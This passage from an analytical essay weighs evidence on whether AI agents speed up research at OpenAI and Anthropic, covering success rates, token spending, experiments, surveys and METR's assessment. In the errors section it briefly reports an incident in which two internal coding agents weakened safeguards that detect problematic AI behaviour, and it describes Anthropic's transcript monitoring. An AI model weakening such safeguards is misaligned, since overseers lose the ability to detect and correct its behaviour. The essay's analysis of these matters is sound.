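|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 1 hour | −19 minutes | 23 minutes |

Doubling the success rate multiplies the saving by about 2.6 when checks are quick, and turns a loss into a modest gain when they are slow. So the improvement from March to October could matter a great deal, provided that researchers can recognise failures.

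Better agents may not explain all of the gain. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and success rates differ enough between tasks for this to matter. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If monitoring made up 20% of a workload and inference code the rest, the overall success rate would be about 36%. If monitoring's share rose to 40%, the overall rate would rise to about 47% without any improvement in the agents.

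For the same reason, a company that hears "46%" and hands over its hardest programming may get something nearer 25%.

A success rate also leaves out how many tasks people delegated. Median agent use rose about 170-fold from late March to October while the success rate doubled, but the number of completed tasks may have more than doubled. If researchers delegated ten times as many tasks, for example, the agents completed twenty times as many. OpenAI could clear up much of the argument about its figures by publishing the task counts.

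### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

In the best-known criticism of OpenAI's numbers, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One of Naam's supporting points, repeated in the later essay on swarms, is that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold.

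At face value, each experiment took about 78 times as many tokens as before, and each doubling of token use came with only 7% more experiments. That would be a terrible return, but the comparison has several problems, some of which make the return look worse than it was and others better.

Both numbers should cover the same months, but Naam's one-line version gives no dates. OpenAI has tracked experiments since January 2025, whereas agent use surged in 2026. If the 1.6 covers the longer period, some of the growth happened before most researchers used agents much, and the true comparison is even less favourable to agents.

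The 124 figure is also sensitive to its starting point, because researchers used agents so little at first. Median spending was 43 times its late-March level by mid-August and 171 times that level by October. Since moving the end date by two months can quadruple the multiple, an argument should not rely heavily on it.

Naam writes "per researcher" for both figures, but OpenAI counts experiments per "active experimenter", presumably someone who ran at least one in the period. If 50 of 100 researchers run 10 experiments each, and later 80 of them run 16 each, the figure per active experimenter rises by a factor of 1.6, but the total rises by a factor of 2.56, from 500 to 1,280. Agents may well have enabled people to run experiments for the first time, and OpenAI's measure would leave out most of that gain.

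A small expense can rise 124-fold and still be small. If a researcher costs $3,000 a day (an invented figure), spending $600 a day on agents adds 20% to the cost, and a 60% rise in useful experiments would more than justify it. At October's $2,400, agents add 80%, and a 60% rise would not be enough. This calculation favours the agents because it leaves out the cost of running the experiments.

Computing power is the most important thing that changed at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents, so agents don't account for all of the 1.6.

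The same fact is also the best reply to Naam. AI experiments need chips, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. When the chips are busy, an agent that prepares an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day only makes the queue longer. The researcher saves most of a day, but the lab runs hardly any more experiments. OpenAI makes a similar point, that whatever agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

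The number of experiments doesn't measure their quality. If 5 in 100 experiments used to produce an improvement worth keeping, and agents catch enough bugs and bad designs to raise that to 10, then running 1.6 times as many experiments yields 3.2 times as many improvements. But if agents make experiments so easy to start that people stop thinking first, and the share drops to 3 in 100, the number of improvements falls by 4%.

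The number of experiments is a poor guide to their purpose. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, just after the July shutdown. But between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on OpenAI's strongest class of models went to runs meant largely to test new safety and security measures. Such tests were necessary, but they don't make the next model more capable. When OpenAI restricted those models further on 7 August, their share of the computing power fell by another 59%, and work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

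Naam's contrast is good evidence that token use is a bad measure of research, but much weaker evidence about how much the research gained.

### What the researchers think

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The headcount figure seems to imply that three people with agents can do the work of five without them, a gain of 67% per person.

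Taken together, the two answers suggest something smaller. Economists often describe output as depending on labour *L* and capital, here computing power *K*, as

Y = G × L^a × K^(1 − a)

where G is the factor by which agents raise the team's output and *a* measures how much people matter compared with chips. If losing 40% of the people would just cancel the benefit of the agents, then G × 0.6^a = 1. If losing 30% of the computing power would also just cancel it, then G × 0.7^(1 − a) = 1. Both hold when *a* is about 0.41 and G about 1.23, a gain of 23%.

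That isn't a measure of OpenAI's productivity gain, since the question was hypothetical and the formula assumes that doubling both people and chips doubles output. It does show why giving up many colleagues needn't mean a large rise in output, because losing them reduces output less when chips are the bottleneck. People who use AI have also misjudged their own speed, as in METR's trials.

The interviews in the November report were more mixed. Researchers complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", plausible but poor work that somebody has to read before discarding it. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If this is accurate, agents have begun to contribute to the substance of the research as well as its maintenance. One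 researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Researchers at OpenAI used to take technical problems to other teams, in an internal channel or during office hours. Posts in the channel have declined in 2026, apparently without moving to another channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This modest evidence is in some ways more convincing than more impressive results, because people had no reason to stop asking for help just to make the agents look good. Either the agents solved enough of these problems to make asking unnecessary, or trying them first was at least quicker.

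### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code measures how much code was written, and Kwa estimated a much smaller resulting gain in research. The company has since tried to measure who does the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

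The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own work in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 to 5, where 5 meant full autonomy. No task reached 5, but more than 90% of the work was rated at least collaborative.

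Two copies of Claude judge how much Claude contributes, which is not ideal because models often share blind spots. The larger problem is that the index describes how work gets done without measuring whether more of it gets done. If the 26% took people no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the collaborative part, and the index doesn't measure speed there.

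METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to showing an effect. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This result measures improvement in the models rather than how busy researchers were, and METR had unusually good access. But the assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its judgment.

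A capability index can also accelerate for reasons that don't depend on who writes the code, such as a new training method. OpenAI includes its models' scores on one such index among the outputs in its November report. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had already sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including this index, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

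According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on AI that improves itself, Anthropic thinks AI will most likely keep accelerating software engineering while people remain in control of research on the models.

### Errors and the work of checking

None of these measures accounts for mistakes. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and more corrections followed later in the month. A count of papers on 6 October would have been too high by at least three. The Rundown AI expects checking to be a similar burden if agents begin to propose many improvements to AI systems.

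The burden is already visible in Anthropic's monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This may be a sensible way to use scarce attention, but it relies on the automated checks being right about the rest.

Some agents' mistakes have consequences beyond the work of correcting them. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI incident report of 20 October described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to detect problematic behaviour by AI. Those agents' hours would still have counted towards the agent-workdays. The July attack on Hugging Face also pulled people into safety work. OpenAI estimates that contributions to safety work rose 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and transfers. Some of this increase was planned,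 but a fair account of the gains from agents would subtract the unplanned part.

### Outside the laboratories

Elsewhere there is less evidence, and most of it concerns AI in general rather than agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. This is disappointing, given that agents became ordinary products over the preceding year.

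The figure counts how many companies gained, so it would not change if the same 37% went from a 1% gain in profit to a 4% gain. Competition can also force companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, which benefits customers without raising profits. And the survey covers every kind of AI, so a firm whose staff ask a chatbot to tidy their emails counts as much as one with hundreds of agents. Still, the figure suggests that wider use of AI has not yet led many more companies to see a profit from it.

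Some of that use was never meant to produce anything. theahura (2026), in *Agentics / Tech Things*, writes that Meta tied performance evaluations to the number of tokens each employee used, and that a friend there described people who had two agents talk to each other. This is a second-hand account of an extreme case, but on a usage chart the two agents would look like a team hard at work. No similar account has come out of OpenAI's research organisation, though its researchers have some of the cheapest access to agents anywhere, which gives them a similar but weaker temptation to run agents needlessly.

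### What the figures show about teams

Little of this evidence is about teams. OpenAI's closest measure is the share of researchers who run several agents at once. By October, more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents, though a peak can last only five minutes. The count includes both the agents a researcher starts and the subagents those agents start, so it doesn't distinguish a lead agent with three subagents from four unrelated agents running in separate windows.

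OpenAI doesn't compare the success rates of people who use one agent and people who use four. Even if it did, the heavier users might do better because they have easier tasks, more experience or more computing power. The gains at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore come from AI agents generally, in companies where running several at once has become normal. Controlled comparisons such as Vals AI's are still a better guide to whether a second agent is worth adding.

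### Late gains or mere activity?

Agents may have brought real gains that the figures mostly miss, partly because results take months to appear. An idea that works in a small experiment in August still has to work in larger ones, enter a training run and come out in a model months later. Most of the growth in agent use is only a few months old, so most of its results should not be visible yet. In the meantime, a shortage of chips can hide what agents save, because the figures don't count researchers' freed time. The success rate has doubled, people no longer queue for technical help, researchers would give up colleagues to keep their agents, and METR found that the models were improving faster. These are different kinds of evidence, so a mistake in one wouldn't invalidate the others.

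One reason to think heavy users have gained mostly activity is that their spending has risen more than a hundredfold, while no measure close to actual results has risen by more than a small factor. Cheap access encourages people to start agents whose results they barely look at, and watching, retrying and rereading all add hours. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that expects AI to speed up its own development only with a lot of friction, predicts that the more agents and computing power people use on a problem, "the more loss and repetition shows up." Even the faster progress may owe more to new chips and training methods than to the agents, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with the ideas behind one of its most important recent models.

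The first case is more convincing on whether there is a gain, and the second on how large it is. A company can get twice as much done and still waste most of its tokens. On present evidence, something like this is probably happening at the leading laboratories. The doubling is the least certain part, because METR's estimate is the only one near that size that measures results.

A few observations would separate the two explanations better than another chart of spending.

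| Observation | If the gains are real | If it is mostly activity |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements kept in the main model, for the same computing power | Rise as agent use rises | Stay flat |
| Experiments after new chips arrive | Jump at once, because agents have prepared a backlog | Grow no faster than they used to |
| Share of experiments that change a decision | Holds steady or rises | Falls as the number of experiments grows |
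| Hours people spend correcting accepted work | Grow more slowly than the work | Grow as fast as the work, or faster |
| Results after a cut in the token budget | Drop noticeably | Hardly change |

An ordinary company could also do the last of these. It could halve the token budget for a randomly chosen half of its groups for two months, leave the other groups' budgets unchanged, and compare the accepted results and the hours people worked. A small loss would show that the company had been paying for about twice as many tokens as it needed. It would not prove that agents are useless, because groups would probably drop their least useful agents first.
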